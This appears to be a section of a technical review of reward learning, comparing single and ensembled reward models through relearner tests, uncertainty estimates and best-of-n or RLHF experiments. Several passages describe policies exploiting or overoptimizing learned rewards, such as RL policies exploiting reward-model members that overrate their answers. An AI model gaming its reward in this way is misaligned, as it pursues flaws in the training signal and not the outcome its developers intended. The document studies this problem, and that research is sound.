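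In the RLHF test, the language model fine-tuned with the first-round reward produced fragments that avoided toxic words but made no sense. More data fixed this problem. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the original reward did, and the text stayed coherent. Bou and colleagues report averages over five fine-tuning runs, but repeating these runs measures variation in RLHF rather than in reward recovery.

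### Why repeated runs would miss this uncertainty

Repeating Bou and colleagues' reward training with new seeds would not reproduce their posterior. Their model has a single most probable set of weights, so every run that maximized the posterior probability until convergence would return those same weights, however wide the posterior was.

The posterior covers only linear rewards on one set of frozen features, so it doesn't capture uncertainty about whether those features are the right ones. Treating the weights as independent also tends to make the estimated variances too small. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that the linear form is restrictive, that poor features can make the reward harder to identify, and that they tested mostly small models against automatic classifiers rather than people.

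None of these studies averages the rewards from independent IRL runs and measures the error of that average against a known reward. Joselowitz and colleagues' set-up would allow this because the target classifier is available. An experimenter could train ten reward models on the same demonstrations, put them on a common scale and compare their average with the classifier. Repeating this with new demonstrations from the same expert, and then with a new expert, would show how much of the remaining error comes from the sample of text and how much from the expert's training.

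## Does an averaged reward train new agents more reliably?

Researchers can test a recovered reward by freezing it, training a new agent on it from scratch, and measuring how much of the true reward the agent collects. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, call this new agent a relearner. If only some runs produce rewards that train good relearners, averaging the rewards from several runs might make training more reliable. Nearly all the evidence on this comes from preference-trained reward models in small simulated environments, not from IRL.

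### Why the original agent is a poor test

When researchers learn a reward from preferences, they usually train an agent and a reward model together. The agent pursues the current reward, people compare clips of its behaviour, and the reward model trains on their choices. If the agent finds a state with an undeserved high score, people soon see clips of that behaviour, and the next version of the reward can correct the mistake. The agent learns from a long series of rewards, each corrected in response to its recent behaviour, while a new agent trained afterwards learns only from the last one.

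The final reward may be accurate only near the original agent's final behaviour. A new agent starts by acting at random, so it passes through states that the original agent stopped visiting long ago or never visited. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 comparisons but trained the reward models on only the latest 3,000. This keeps the reward up to date for an improving agent, but by the end the reward models no longer train on the earliest comparisons, which show unskilled play.

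McKinney and colleagues point out that anyone who only wants an agent for the original environment can keep that agent and discard the reward, but in their view a method used this way has learned a policy rather than a reward. A reward that works on its own would also let researchers train a different kind of agent later or use a better learning algorithm.

### What passing and failing mean

A new agent trained on a recovered reward can fail even if that reward is right, because some tasks are hard to learn from the true reward too. The natural control is to train another new agent on the true reward. *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models* (2023) includes this control in a setting close to IRL, recovering a reward by comparing a generative model of worse behaviour with one of better behaviour. In a maze task, new agents trained on the recovered reward collected 73.72% as much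 reward as agents trained on the true one, while an agent acting at random collected almost none.

A new agent can also succeed when trained on the wrong reward. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained reward models directly on the true reward's values, which should be easier than learning from preferences or behaviour. In two small grid environments, the learned rewards differed substantially from the true one, yet agents trained on either had almost identical returns (total reward per episode). The learned rewards relied on coincidences in those environments, and an agent following one of them in a changed environment could get a true return of zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues' IRL experiments were a stricter test because they trained new agents in mazes and robot bodies that the expert had never used.

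### Early experiments

Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble of three reward models and tested each part of their method by removing it on its own. When they replaced the ensemble with a single model, they also had to choose comparisons at random, because their usual method chose the ones on which the members disagreed most. The effect of averaging is therefore best judged against another of their variants, which kept the ensemble but also chose comparisons at random. They plot the results as learning curves for the original agents and don't say in their discussion how much averaging contributed.

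Another variant was closer to a relearner test because Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, so the reward received no corrections as the agent improved. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys. The reward was presumably still an average of three models, since only the timing of the comparisons changed. All three had learned from early play, so averaging them could not add information about skilled play.

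Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used a single reward model. They had found that choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement was no better than choosing them at random, and that it slowed down the reward model's updates. They also froze learned rewards and trained new agents on them. McKinney and colleagues report that in this test a frozen reward could fail to produce the right behaviour even though the original agent behaved well. The paper gave the test only half a page and did not examine what makes such failures more or less likely.

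### Two rooms

McKinney and colleagues compared single rewards with averaged ones in a 20-by-20 grid. A wall with a gap two cells wide divides the grid into an inside and an outside room, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. A program answered 2,500 preference queries by sampling from a Bradley-Terry model of the true reward. For the ensemble, they trained five reward models on resampled comparisons and averaged their normalized scores. They used 20 seeds.

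The environment was small, so they calculated the best policy for each learned reward directly, with a little randomness in its choices, instead of training the relearners by trial and error. Any difference between relearners therefore came from the rewards.

When trained on a single reward, some relearners did much better than the original agents, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When trained on the average of a five-member ensemble, every relearner did at least as well as its original agent. The original agents performed about equally well with and without the ensemble, so a researcher who looked only at them would have seen no benefit from averaging.

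Twenty successes don't rule out occasional failures. If 14% of ensembles produced a bad relearner, all 20 would still succeed about 5% of the time.

### Why averaging helped

The original agents mostly stayed inside, so the comparisons contained little information about the cells outside the room. A single reward model often gave some of those cells high scores by chance. If one of those scores was higher than any score inside, the best policy for that reward was to leave the room. Ensemble members tend to give high scores to different outside cells, so averaging lowers those scores. Inside the room, where the data constrain the scores, the members agree and the average stays high.

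To see how strong this effect can be, suppose that the best visited cell has a score of 2 from every member. There are also 200 unvisited cells, about the size of the outside room, and each member gives them random Gaussian scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance that at least one unvisited cell scores above 2 is:

| Reward | Correlation between members' errors | Chance of a misleading peak |
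|---|---|---|
| One model | – | 99% |
| Average of five | 0 | 0.08% |
| Average of five | 0.2 | 8% |
| Average of five | 0.6 | 78% |

Averaging five independent models almost eliminates the problem, but at a correlation of 0.6 most ensembles would still mislead a relearner.

The correlation in the two-room experiment was probably low because of how the input was encoded. Each reward model received a list with a 1 for the agent's current cell and a 0 for every other cell, so each cell had its own weights in the first layer. Training changes those weights only if the cell appears in a comparison, so an unvisited cell's score depends heavily on random starting weights, which differ between members. Members of a finetune ensemble have much more in common, so their misleading peaks could easily coincide.

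Averaging also worked well here because the outside room was worse. If that room had contained a better reward that the original agent never found, averaging would still have flattened the scores there, and the relearners would have reliably stayed inside and missed it.

### More practice, worse rewards

McKinney and colleagues also ran relearner tests on HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that earns reward for running forwards. They varied how long the original agent trained during reward learning, from 1 million to 8 million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons at 2,000. For each training length, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five relearners on each resulting reward.

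When the original agents trained for longer, they performed better, but new agents trained on the learned rewards performed worse. With 8 million steps, the comparisons came mostly from skilled running, while with 1 million they covered good and bad behaviour more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the rewards overfitted to skilled running and so guided beginners poorly. Each reward was a single network, so they did not test ensembles on this task. If their explanation is right, averaging rewards learned from the same lopsided comparisons might not help much, because every member of the ensemble would lack the same information.

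Extra practice didn't harm relearners in a simpler test, a 10-by-10 grid with a goal in one corner. After 400,000 steps, the learned rewards had moved further from the true reward, by a measure that ignores potential shaping and scale, but the relearners performed about as well as before. McKinney and colleagues found that ensembles and shorter practice helped in their small experiments, but they caution that these methods may not solve the problem in larger ones.

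### Separating the reward from the policy training

A relearner on HalfCheetah can fail because its reward is bad or because its own training went badly. Training several relearners on each reward makes it possible to separate these causes. Write the true return of relearner j on reward i as

$$Y_{ij} = \mu + A_i + E_{ij}$$

where μ is the average return over all rewards and relearners, A_i is the effect of reward i, and E_ij is the effect of chance in training that relearner. Let A have variance σ_A² and E have variance σ_E². Relearners on the same reward have the same A_i, so the spread among them estimates σ_E². The average return of J relearners on one reward has variance

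$$\sigma_A^2 + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{J}$$

Subtracting σ_E²/J from the observed variance of these averages gives an estimate of σ_A².

For example, suppose each reward has five relearners, the returns of relearners trained on the same reward have a variance of 4, and the ten rewards' average returns have a variance of 9.8. Then σ_A² is 9.8 − 4/5 = 9, so differences between rewards account for 9/13, or about 69%, of the variance in a single relearner's return. McKinney and colleagues report average returns with 90% confidence bands, but not these two variances.

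With the same invented variances, the precision of the overall average depends mostly on the number of rewards:

| Rewards | Relearners per reward | Total relearners | Standard error of the average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.51 |

Treating the 50 relearners in the first row as independent would give a standard error of about 0.51, roughly half the correct value. Training one relearner on each of 50 rewards would make 0.51 correct, but a researcher couldn't then separate the two variances. Some studies account for even fewer sources of uncertainty. The confidence intervals in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* reflect only the finite number of episodes used to evaluate a trained policy, so they don't show how much results would vary with a new reward or a new relearner.

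Averaging rewards can reduce σ_A² but not σ_E². The reduction needn't follow the 1/M rule, because returns are not proportional to errors in the reward. In the example with 200 unvisited cells, averaging five independent models cut the chance of failure from 99% to 0.08%, far more than a factor of five. Averaging can also raise the mean return. An experiment should report that as well as the spread, because ten rewards that all train equally bad agents would have a σ_A² of zero.

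An ensemble may also be unable to reduce part of σ_A². McKinney and colleagues trained each of their ten HalfCheetah rewards with a separate original agent and separate comparisons. The members of an ensemble usually learn from one original agent's comparisons, so averaging them removes differences due to the reward models' seeds but not those due to the data. To measure the effects of seeds and data separately, an experimenter could collect several sets of comparisons, train several reward models on each set, and train several relearners on each reward model. Repeating the relearner training with averages of the reward models from each set would then show how much an ensemble helps.

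### How much does policy training vary?

If most of the variation comes from policy training, even a perfect reward won't give consistent agents. In *Why2Speak*, for example, one of the two objectives used a fixed rule instead of a learned reward, giving a language model one point for correctly deciding whether to speak in a group conversation. The dependence gap, which measures how much the model's decisions depend on the content of its reasoning, still varied widely between the three seeds trained on this rule. No ensemble of reward models could have reduced that spread. However, the gap doesn't show how much the return would vary.

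Christiano and colleagues compared agents trained on learned rewards with agents trained on the true reward in simulated robot tasks. With 700 comparisons, average performance was similar, but training on learned rewards tended to be less stable and more variable. Reward learning therefore seems to have added variation, even with an ensemble of three reward models.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) tested five preference-based methods with nine seeds each on four tasks: setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin, controlling traffic and watering tomatoes in a small grid. In several settings, the returns had extreme values or fell into two separate clusters, so the paper discarded the two best and two worst seeds and averaged the other five. Each seed changed the policy, the reward model, the environment's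 randomness and the preference labels together, so the spread in returns can't be attributed to policy training alone.

### Later tests

One of the five methods in that study followed Christiano and colleagues and used an ensemble of five reward models. After each batch of preferences, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new reward models on all the data so far and then trained a policy on the result. In the tomato task, the policy started from random weights each time, so each round was close to a relearner test of an ensemble. The results were unstable. They attribute such instability to how small changes in a reward can cause large changes in a policy's performance. The experiment had no matching version with a single reward model, so it doesn't show whether the ensemble made the results more stable.

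Their own method starts with a human-written reward and learns a correction from preferences, without an ensemble. In each round, it trains a policy on the current reward and asks for comparisons between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's. The new data therefore come from the states that an agent pursuing the current reward reaches, including those it exploits. An ensemble averages out some of the mistakes in such states but collects no information about them.

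Citing McKinney and colleagues' results, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then ran a relearner test. New policies trained on the corrected rewards with three new seeds were close to optimal in the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks. Longer training improved the results in the pandemic task, but performance in the insulin task eventually deteriorated when policies trained for much longer than they had during reward learning. Whether a reward passes a relearner test can therefore depend on how long the new agent trains.

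## How much do language reward models disagree, and does disagreement reveal error?

In the two-room grid, averaging worked because the reward models disagreed about the cells their data didn't cover. Language reward models usually start from pretrained weights, often the same ones, so they may make the same mistakes on unfamiliar text and hardly disagree there. Disagreement is a useful warning only if it tends to be larger where the models are wrong. The experiments on this use language reward models, nearly all trained on preferences, rather than repeated IRL runs.

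### Equal accuracy, different choices

Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models, five from each of five pretrainings of T5, for each of three tasks and three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The pretraining seed set both the initial weights and the sample of web text. Two tasks used human preferences, between summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) and between replies from a digital assistant (Helpfulness). In the third, XSum/NLI, the models learned from individually labelled examples to judge whether a summary is consistent with its source. Average accuracy on held-out data, with the standard deviation across the 25 models, was:

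| Size | TL;DR | Helpfulness | XSum/NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220M | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 86.7 ± 0.9 |
| 770M | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 88.3 ± 1.2 |
| 3B | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 91.3 ± 0.5 |

Models with the same accuracy can make different judgements. Two models that are each 71.4% accurate both get 28.6% of the comparisons wrong. Their disagreement can range from zero, if they get the same comparisons wrong, to 57% of all comparisons, if their errors don't overlap. The small standard deviations are compatible with either extreme.

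Eisenstein and colleagues measured agreement directly by having the reward models choose the best of n answers to the same prompt. With 16 answers, two models from different pretraining runs chose different winners 55% to 61% of the time, depending on model size and the preference task. Two models from the same pretraining run did so roughly 30% to 45% of the time.

A different winner matters little if the two answers are almost equally good. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also scored each winner with the other reward models. For the largest models on TL;DR, a randomly chosen summary had an average reward of 0.67. The best of 64 had an average reward of 2.88 according to the model that chose it, 2.63 according to models from the same pretraining, and 2.35 according to models from different pretrainings. The model that made the choice therefore saw a gain of 2.21, and the others confirmed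 89% and 76% of it. The same calculation for smaller sets gives:

| Summaries to choose from | Same winner, same pretraining | Same winner, different pretraining | Gain confirmed, same pretraining | Gain confirmed, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 90% | 76% |
| 4 | 74% | 62% | 89% | 76% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 89% | 76% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 89% | 76% |

As the set of summaries grows, the reward models' choices of the best one diverge quickly, but the confirmed share of the gain hardly changes. A larger set has more near-ties at the top, where a small difference in scoring can change the winner, so the frequent changes of winner overstate the disagreement. The shortfall in reward still grows when models from other pretrainings score the winner, from 0.15 for the better of two summaries to 0.53 for the best of 64.

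If the scores are roughly Gaussian, the confirmed share equals the correlation c between two models' scores for answers to one prompt. The choices between two summaries provide a check, because two models with correlation c should then choose the same one with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin c}{\pi}$$

The observed 86% and 78% correspond to correlations of 0.90 and 0.77, which is close to the first estimate.

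Comparing only models from one pretraining suggests that 11% of the gain from best-of-64 is specific to the model that made the choice. Comparing models from different pretrainings raises that estimate to 24%. The 13-point difference comes from the pretraining seed, so every member of a finetune ensemble shares that error. The difference was 15 points for the smallest models and 19 for the middle size, so larger models did not clearly reduce it. The other 76% of the gain may not be real improvement either, because all 25 models learned from the same human preferences.

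### Agreement during RLHF

RLHF moves the policy much further from the starting model than best-of-n does. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt every 2,000 training steps and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell during training, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak. It was also substantially lower for pairs of reward models from different pretraining runs. They conclude that RLHF leads the policy to produce text for which the preference data no longer determine the reward.

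The correlation could also have fallen because RLHF makes the answers more alike. Suppose the part of the reward that two models agree on has a variance of 3 across answers to a prompt, and each model's own error has a variance of 1. Their scores then have a correlation of 3/4. If the answers become more alike, so that the common part has a variance of only 1, the correlation drops to 1/2 even though neither model's errors have grown. Correlations can't separate these explanations, but the variance of the models' scores could, if it is measured in a way that ignores harmless differences.

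### Ten heads, measured in two ways

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan report such variances for ten reward heads on a frozen Gemma-2B-IT in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*. This is almost certainly the same ensemble that Banerjee and colleagues describe in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, so the two papers should count as one measurement. Both give the same base model, about 50,000 preference pairs, 4,125 and 2,060 training steps, and training times of 51 and 7 hours. Both also illustrate the disagreement with the same answer about who created Superman, and report a lowest median variance of 3.81.

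For each pair in four parts of RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with a known preferred answer, Banerjee and colleagues calculated two variances across the heads. One is the variance of the preferred answer's score, and the other is the variance of the difference between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. The last column below is a rough estimate from their averages:

| RewardBench part | Variance of the score, mean (median) | Variance of the difference, mean (median) | Share of score variance specific to the answer |
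|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 (3.81) | 2.37 (1.38) | 28% |
| Chat-Hard | 4.95 (4.53) | 0.80 (0.24) | 8% |
| Safety | 5.56 (5.14) | 1.56 (0.85) | 14% |
| Reasoning | 4.71 (4.44) | 0.09 (0.01) | 1% |

On a scale that they give as 1 to 20, a variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2 points, which sounds like a lot of disagreement. But the variance of raw scores includes harmless differences in the heads' zero points, or offsets, while subtracting one answer's score from the other's removes them:

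$$\mathrm{Var}(r_1 - r_2) = \mathrm{Var}(r_1) + \mathrm{Var}(r_2) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_1, r_2)$$

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers, and the variances are across heads. If the heads differed only by offsets, the result would be zero. If their disagreements about the two answers were unrelated, it would equal the sum of the two variances. The last column of the table shows the measured variance divided by that sum, assuming that the rejected answer's score varies as much as the preferred one's. On the Reasoning pairs, about 99% of the apparent disagreement is common to both answers and doesn't affect which one scores higher.

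The raw variances are similar in all four parts, but the variances of the differences range from 0.09 to 2.37. Random initial weights that remain after training would produce this pattern, because a head's initial weights on features that most texts share add roughly the same amount to every score the head gives.

The variance of differences is also flawed because it still depends on scale. If three heads score the preferred answer 9, 10 and 11 points above the other, the variance is 1, even though all three rank the same answer first. If the differences are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the variance is only 0.02, but one head ranks the other answer first. The larger variance on Chat than on Chat-Hard may partly reflect this, since easier pairs tend to have larger differences. Testing whether heads differ in their preferences would require counting how often they rank the answers differently.

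These heads also share all of the base model's features, so the figures exclude any disagreement that separate finetuning or pretraining would produce. The 1% on Reasoning could mean that the preferences are well determined, or that ten heads using the same features are unlikely to disagree.

Banerjee and colleagues use the variance to decide how far a policy may move. Their theory assumes that the learned reward is the true reward plus Gaussian noise with mean zero, so the shared error b is zero and disagreement reflects all the error. Under that assumption, it is right to be cautious where the variance is high. Whether it holds for language reward models is an empirical question.

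### Does disagreement predict error?

Gleave and Irving tested this with ensembles finetuned from one pretrained language model. Each member had its own random final layer and, in most experiments, its own random half of the comparisons, each counted twice. The true probability that people prefer one summary to another is unknown, so they trained a model on the full set of human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth. They used that model to generate new labels, trained ensembles on part of the data, and measured how far the ensembles' predicted probabilities were from that model's.

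They measured disagreement as the variance of the members' predicted probabilities. A probability depends only on the difference between two scores, so this measure excludes the offsets that inflate the variance of raw scores. It also separates two kinds of uncertainty. If three members all give a summary a 50% chance of winning, they may be correctly predicting that people are split. If they give it 10%, 50% and 90%, the average is the same, but at least two of them must be wrong. These cases look the same if you check only the average, which is why the ensembles could have well-calibrated averages (outcomes predicted at 60% happened about 60% of the time) and still be poor at locating their own errors.

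The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 for ensembles of three and 0.36 for ensembles of 42. It also increased modestly with model size. Giving each member different data seemed to help slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant. At best, disagreement explained 13% of the variation in error.

Suppose a researcher flags the half of the comparisons with the most disagreement. If the relationship is roughly Gaussian, a correlation of 0.36 means that about 62% of the flagged comparisons will have above-median error, compared with 58% for a correlation of 0.25 and 50% for random flagging. Flagging by disagreement is therefore better than chance, but it would still miss many of the larger errors.

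Gleave and Irving suggest, by extrapolating the trend, that ensembles with thousands of members might be good enough. That looks optimistic. More members give a less noisy estimate of the variance. For Gaussian scores, the estimate's standard error is about 100% of the true variance with three members and 22% with 42. If this is the only reason that the correlation rises, then with M members it should be

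$$c_M = \frac{c_\infty}{\sqrt{1 + k/(M-1)}}$$

where c_∞ is the limit for an unlimited ensemble and k depends on how much the true variance differs between comparisons. Fitting the formula to 0.25 and 0.36 gives k = 2.4 and a limit of about 0.37. The fit uses only two points and treats rank correlations like ordinary ones, so it is rough, but it suggests that 42 members had already captured most of what disagreement could reveal.

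The test was also fairly favorable to the ensembles. The ground truth came from a model trained on human preferences, so any bias in those preferences counted as correct. The remaining errors came mainly from having less data, and retrained models ought to differ on errors of that kind.

### Choosing what to label next

Disagreement might still be useful for active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the comparisons that people label. Gleave and Irving gave a model with 417 million parameters access to the TL;DR comparisons and let it reveal 4,096 labels. It repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of one. They tried four ways to choose it:

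- at random
- by the average prediction closest to 50%
- by the largest variance between ensemble members
- by the highest reward according to a randomly chosen member

None of the last three methods was significantly more accurate than random choice across five seeds. The second method may fail because it favours comparisons on which people disagree, and labels for those comparisons contain little information. The third was meant to avoid this problem, so its failure suggests that disagreement among the ensemble members was a poor guide to what they still had to learn. Gleave and Irving caution that they tested only summarization, and that writing new summaries for comparison might have produced more informative pairs than choosing from an existing pool.

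They suspect that the members were too alike because all of them started from one pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues' later results support part of this explanation, since models from different pretraining runs disagreed more. But more disagreement helps only if it occurs on the answers that the models score wrongly, and the study did not measure how well disagreement predicted the error on each answer. Shared pretraining may not be the whole explanation. In Atari, where the reward models had no language pretraining, Christiano and colleagues had mixed results with disagreement-based selection, and Ibarz and colleagues found it no better than random choice.

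### Four methods on one benchmark

*RewardUQ* compares four ways to estimate a reward's uncertainty: an ensemble of small neural heads, an ensemble of LoRA adapters, dropout and the Bayesian linear head. The dropout method has no separate reward model and instead derives the reward from how much more probable an answer is under a finetuned language model than under the original. The study used three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs each and base models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, although the LoRA and dropout methods stopped at 4 billion because of the compute they required. It tested the resulting models on RewardBench.

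Each method gives an answer an interval, its reward plus or minus a multiple of the uncertainty. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two answers don't overlap. The main score rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones:

$$\frac{CT}{a + 0.2(1 - a)} - \frac{CF}{(1 - a) + 0.2a}$$

where a is the accuracy, CT is the fraction of all pairs with a confident correct prediction and CF the fraction with a confident wrong one. Here are three invented methods that each rank 800 of 1,000 pairs correctly:

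| Method | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence tracks accuracy | 600 | 60 | 0.55 |
| Always confident | 800 | 200 | 0.40 |
| Confident on a random 70% | 560 | 140 | 0.28 |

The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings but scored below the ensemble of small heads on one of the three datasets. The best results therefore usually came from a single trained head rather than from repeated training. The base model's size and initialization mattered most, particularly whether the model had already learned to score answers. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

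The methods were similarly well calibrated in the settings the study examined in detail. Predicted probabilities differed from observed frequencies by less than 0.1 on average. Smaller models mostly predicted probabilities near 50%, and their more confident predictions tended to be slightly overconfident.

The calibration error of the interval bounds was even lower, below 0.01, but a low value is easy to achieve on this measure. It penalizes a lower bound only for being above the observed frequency, and an upper bound only for being below it. A method that gave bounds of 0% and 100% for every pair would have no error. *RewardUQ* also rejected settings that exceeded a limit on this error when it tuned the methods, so the low values partly result from that selection.

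The intervals have the same problem with offsets as the variance of raw scores. If three heads score a pair of answers (1, 0), (3, 2) and (5, 4), every head prefers the first answer by exactly 1. But the answers' average scores are 3 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 2, so intervals of one standard deviation overlap widely and the prediction counts as unconfident. *RewardUQ* trains its ensembles with the centring penalty to reduce these offsets. An interval for the difference between the two scores would avoid the problem, because each head's offset cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

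### What a warning is worth

These results fit Krogh and Vedelsby's point that high disagreement implies a large average error among the members, but members that agree can still have a large average error. The same logic applies to repeated IRL runs, but Joselowitz, Kim, Bou and their colleagues did not test whether disagreement between independent runs predicts error.

Low disagreement is even less reassuring when a policy is optimized against the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimate it far from the training data. RLHF can move a policy into such regions, where the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. A penalty on disagreement doesn't discourage these shared errors and may even steer the policy towards them.

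Disagreement can help people decide which answers to check first, as long as they also check a random sample of the high-scoring answers on which the ensemble members agree. If they check 100 of those and find no mistakes, the true error rate for such answers is probably below 3%. That estimate applies only to the policy that produced the answers, so they would need a new sample after further training.

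## Does optimizing against an ensemble give better language models?

An ensemble can improve a language model even if disagreement among its members predicts individual errors poorly. It only has to lead best-of-n or RLHF to better answers than a single reward model would. Nearly all the experiments below use reward models trained on preferences, and none uses rewards recovered by IRL.

### A reward model as the truth

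In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) adopted a design in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human judgement. The gold model both labels the training data and scores the results, so the experimenters know the true reward of every answer. Theirs had 7 billion parameters and came from AlpacaFarm, a set of data and models for simulating RLHF. The policy, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, wrote two answers to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the higher-scoring answer as preferred. In a second version of the data, Coste and colleagues mislabelled 25% of the pairs, because human annotators often disagree about that much.

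For each version, Coste and colleagues trained a finetune ensemble of five 44-million-parameter reward models, changing only the seed. All five were trained on the same wrong labels, so they probably shared some of the error that the noise caused. The team tried three aggregation rules: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

They ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 hours of graphics-processor time. The KL divergence at that point is about 8.4, compared with 1.8 for n = 16. To estimate performance at every n from one set of N answers, they sorted the answers from the lowest reward-model score to the highest. In a random draw of n answers, the one in position i wins if the other n − 1 all come from lower positions, which has probability

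$$\binom{i-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives an unbiased estimate. With four answers and n = 2, for example, the answers in positions 2, 3 and 4 win with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

Optimizing against an ensemble gave a final gold score up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. Optimizing against the ensemble's minimum or variance-penalized mean did not cause overoptimization in either case, but optimizing against the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. A single member that overrates an answer raises the mean, but usually not the minimum.

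These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward's zero point is arbitrary. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 is 75%, but if every score were 1 point higher, the same rise would be only 21%. Win rates avoid this problem because they only compare which answer has the higher gold score on each prompt. The variance-penalized ensemble's answers beat a single reward model's answers 57.2% of the time with clean labels and 58.2% with noisy ones, so by this measure the noise hardly changed the benefit. The percentage gain may have grown mainly because noise lowered the single models' scores, which are the base of the percentage. With noisy labels, the mean won 57.8% of the time and the minimum 58.3%, so overoptimization had hurt the mean very little even at n = 12,500.

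The single models also differed from each other. With clean labels, the one with the highest loss on held-out comparisons didn't overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. A researcher who chose among them by held-out loss could therefore have picked a worse model.

### Reinforcement learning against the ensemble

Coste and colleagues ran RLHF with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves the policy in many small steps. Without a KL penalty, the policies still overoptimized the ensemble's minimum and variance-penalized mean, though less than they overoptimized a single reward model. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented overoptimization of the ensemble without notably reducing performance. Preventing it with a single reward model required a weight of 0.2, which significantly reduced performance.

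The choice of aggregation rule mattered more for PPO than for best-of-n. These are the win rates against single reward models with noisy labels, for ensembles of smaller and larger members:

| Size of each member | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, mean − variance | PPO, mean | PPO, mean − variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

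With the smallest reward models, averaging alone gave PPO almost no advantage over a single model. Coste and colleagues suggest that the policy exploited whichever members overrated its answers. In the runs with 44-million-parameter members and noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimized the mean, but only about 20% when it optimized the variance-penalized score. The penalty therefore kept the policy close to answers the members agreed on, whether or not their scores were correct.

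In one sample, the policies were asked for the closest airport to Seattle. The PPO policy trained on a single reward model answered Seattle-Tacoma, then repeated many times that it is a major hub for many airlines. The policies trained on the minimum and on the variance-penalized mean repeated themselves much less. But one put the airport 43 miles away and the other put it 70 miles east of the city, so at least one distance was wrong.

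Coste and colleagues averaged their main PPO comparison over three policy seeds and used one seed for most of the others. For the main comparison, they also chose each method's KL penalty by its final performance. A developer without a gold model would have to choose it another way.

### More members, larger members, more data

In Coste and colleagues' experiments, ensembles of four members performed noticeably better than ensembles of three, but usually about as well as ensembles of five. Under the 1/M rule, a fourth member reduces the run-specific variance from 33% of its original value to 25%, and a fifth reduces it to 20%. This would explain diminishing returns, but not such a sudden stop. Some of the pattern may be chance, because each setting was run with only one PPO seed.

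Ensembles helped at every reward-model size that Coste and colleagues tried. The largest reward model had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy, and PPO progressed so slowly against it that the researchers doubled the training to 6,000 steps. Ensembles also helped when the researchers varied the amount of preference data or raised the label noise to 35%. In best-of-n, ensembles had the highest win rate over single models when their members were largest, so there is no sign that larger reward models make ensembles unnecessary.

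### Ensembles trained on human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues tested finetune and pretrain ensembles, each with five members drawn from their 25 reward models for each task and size. They trained the reward models for summaries (TL;DR) and assistant replies (Helpfulness) on human choices. The table gives the share of prompts on which the best of n answers beat an answer from the starting model, according to a larger reward model, T5-XXL. The ensembles averaged their members' scores, and n was 64 for TL;DR and 32 for Helpfulness.

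| Task and member size | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220M | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| TL;DR, 770M | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| TL;DR, 3B | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness, 220M | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Helpfulness, 770M | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Helpfulness, 3B | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

For the largest models on TL;DR, a finetune ensemble reduced the share of losses from 14.7% to 12.7%, and a pretrain ensemble reduced it to 10.0%. More than half of the pretrain ensemble's benefit therefore depended on varying the pretraining seed.

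The table also shows how adding members compares with using a larger model. A pretrain ensemble of five 770M models, with 3.85 billion parameters in total, did about as well as a single 3B model on TL;DR and slightly better on Helpfulness. But an ensemble of very small models is not a good substitute for a capable one. Five 220M models, with 1.1 billion parameters in total, did much worse on TL;DR than a single 770M model.

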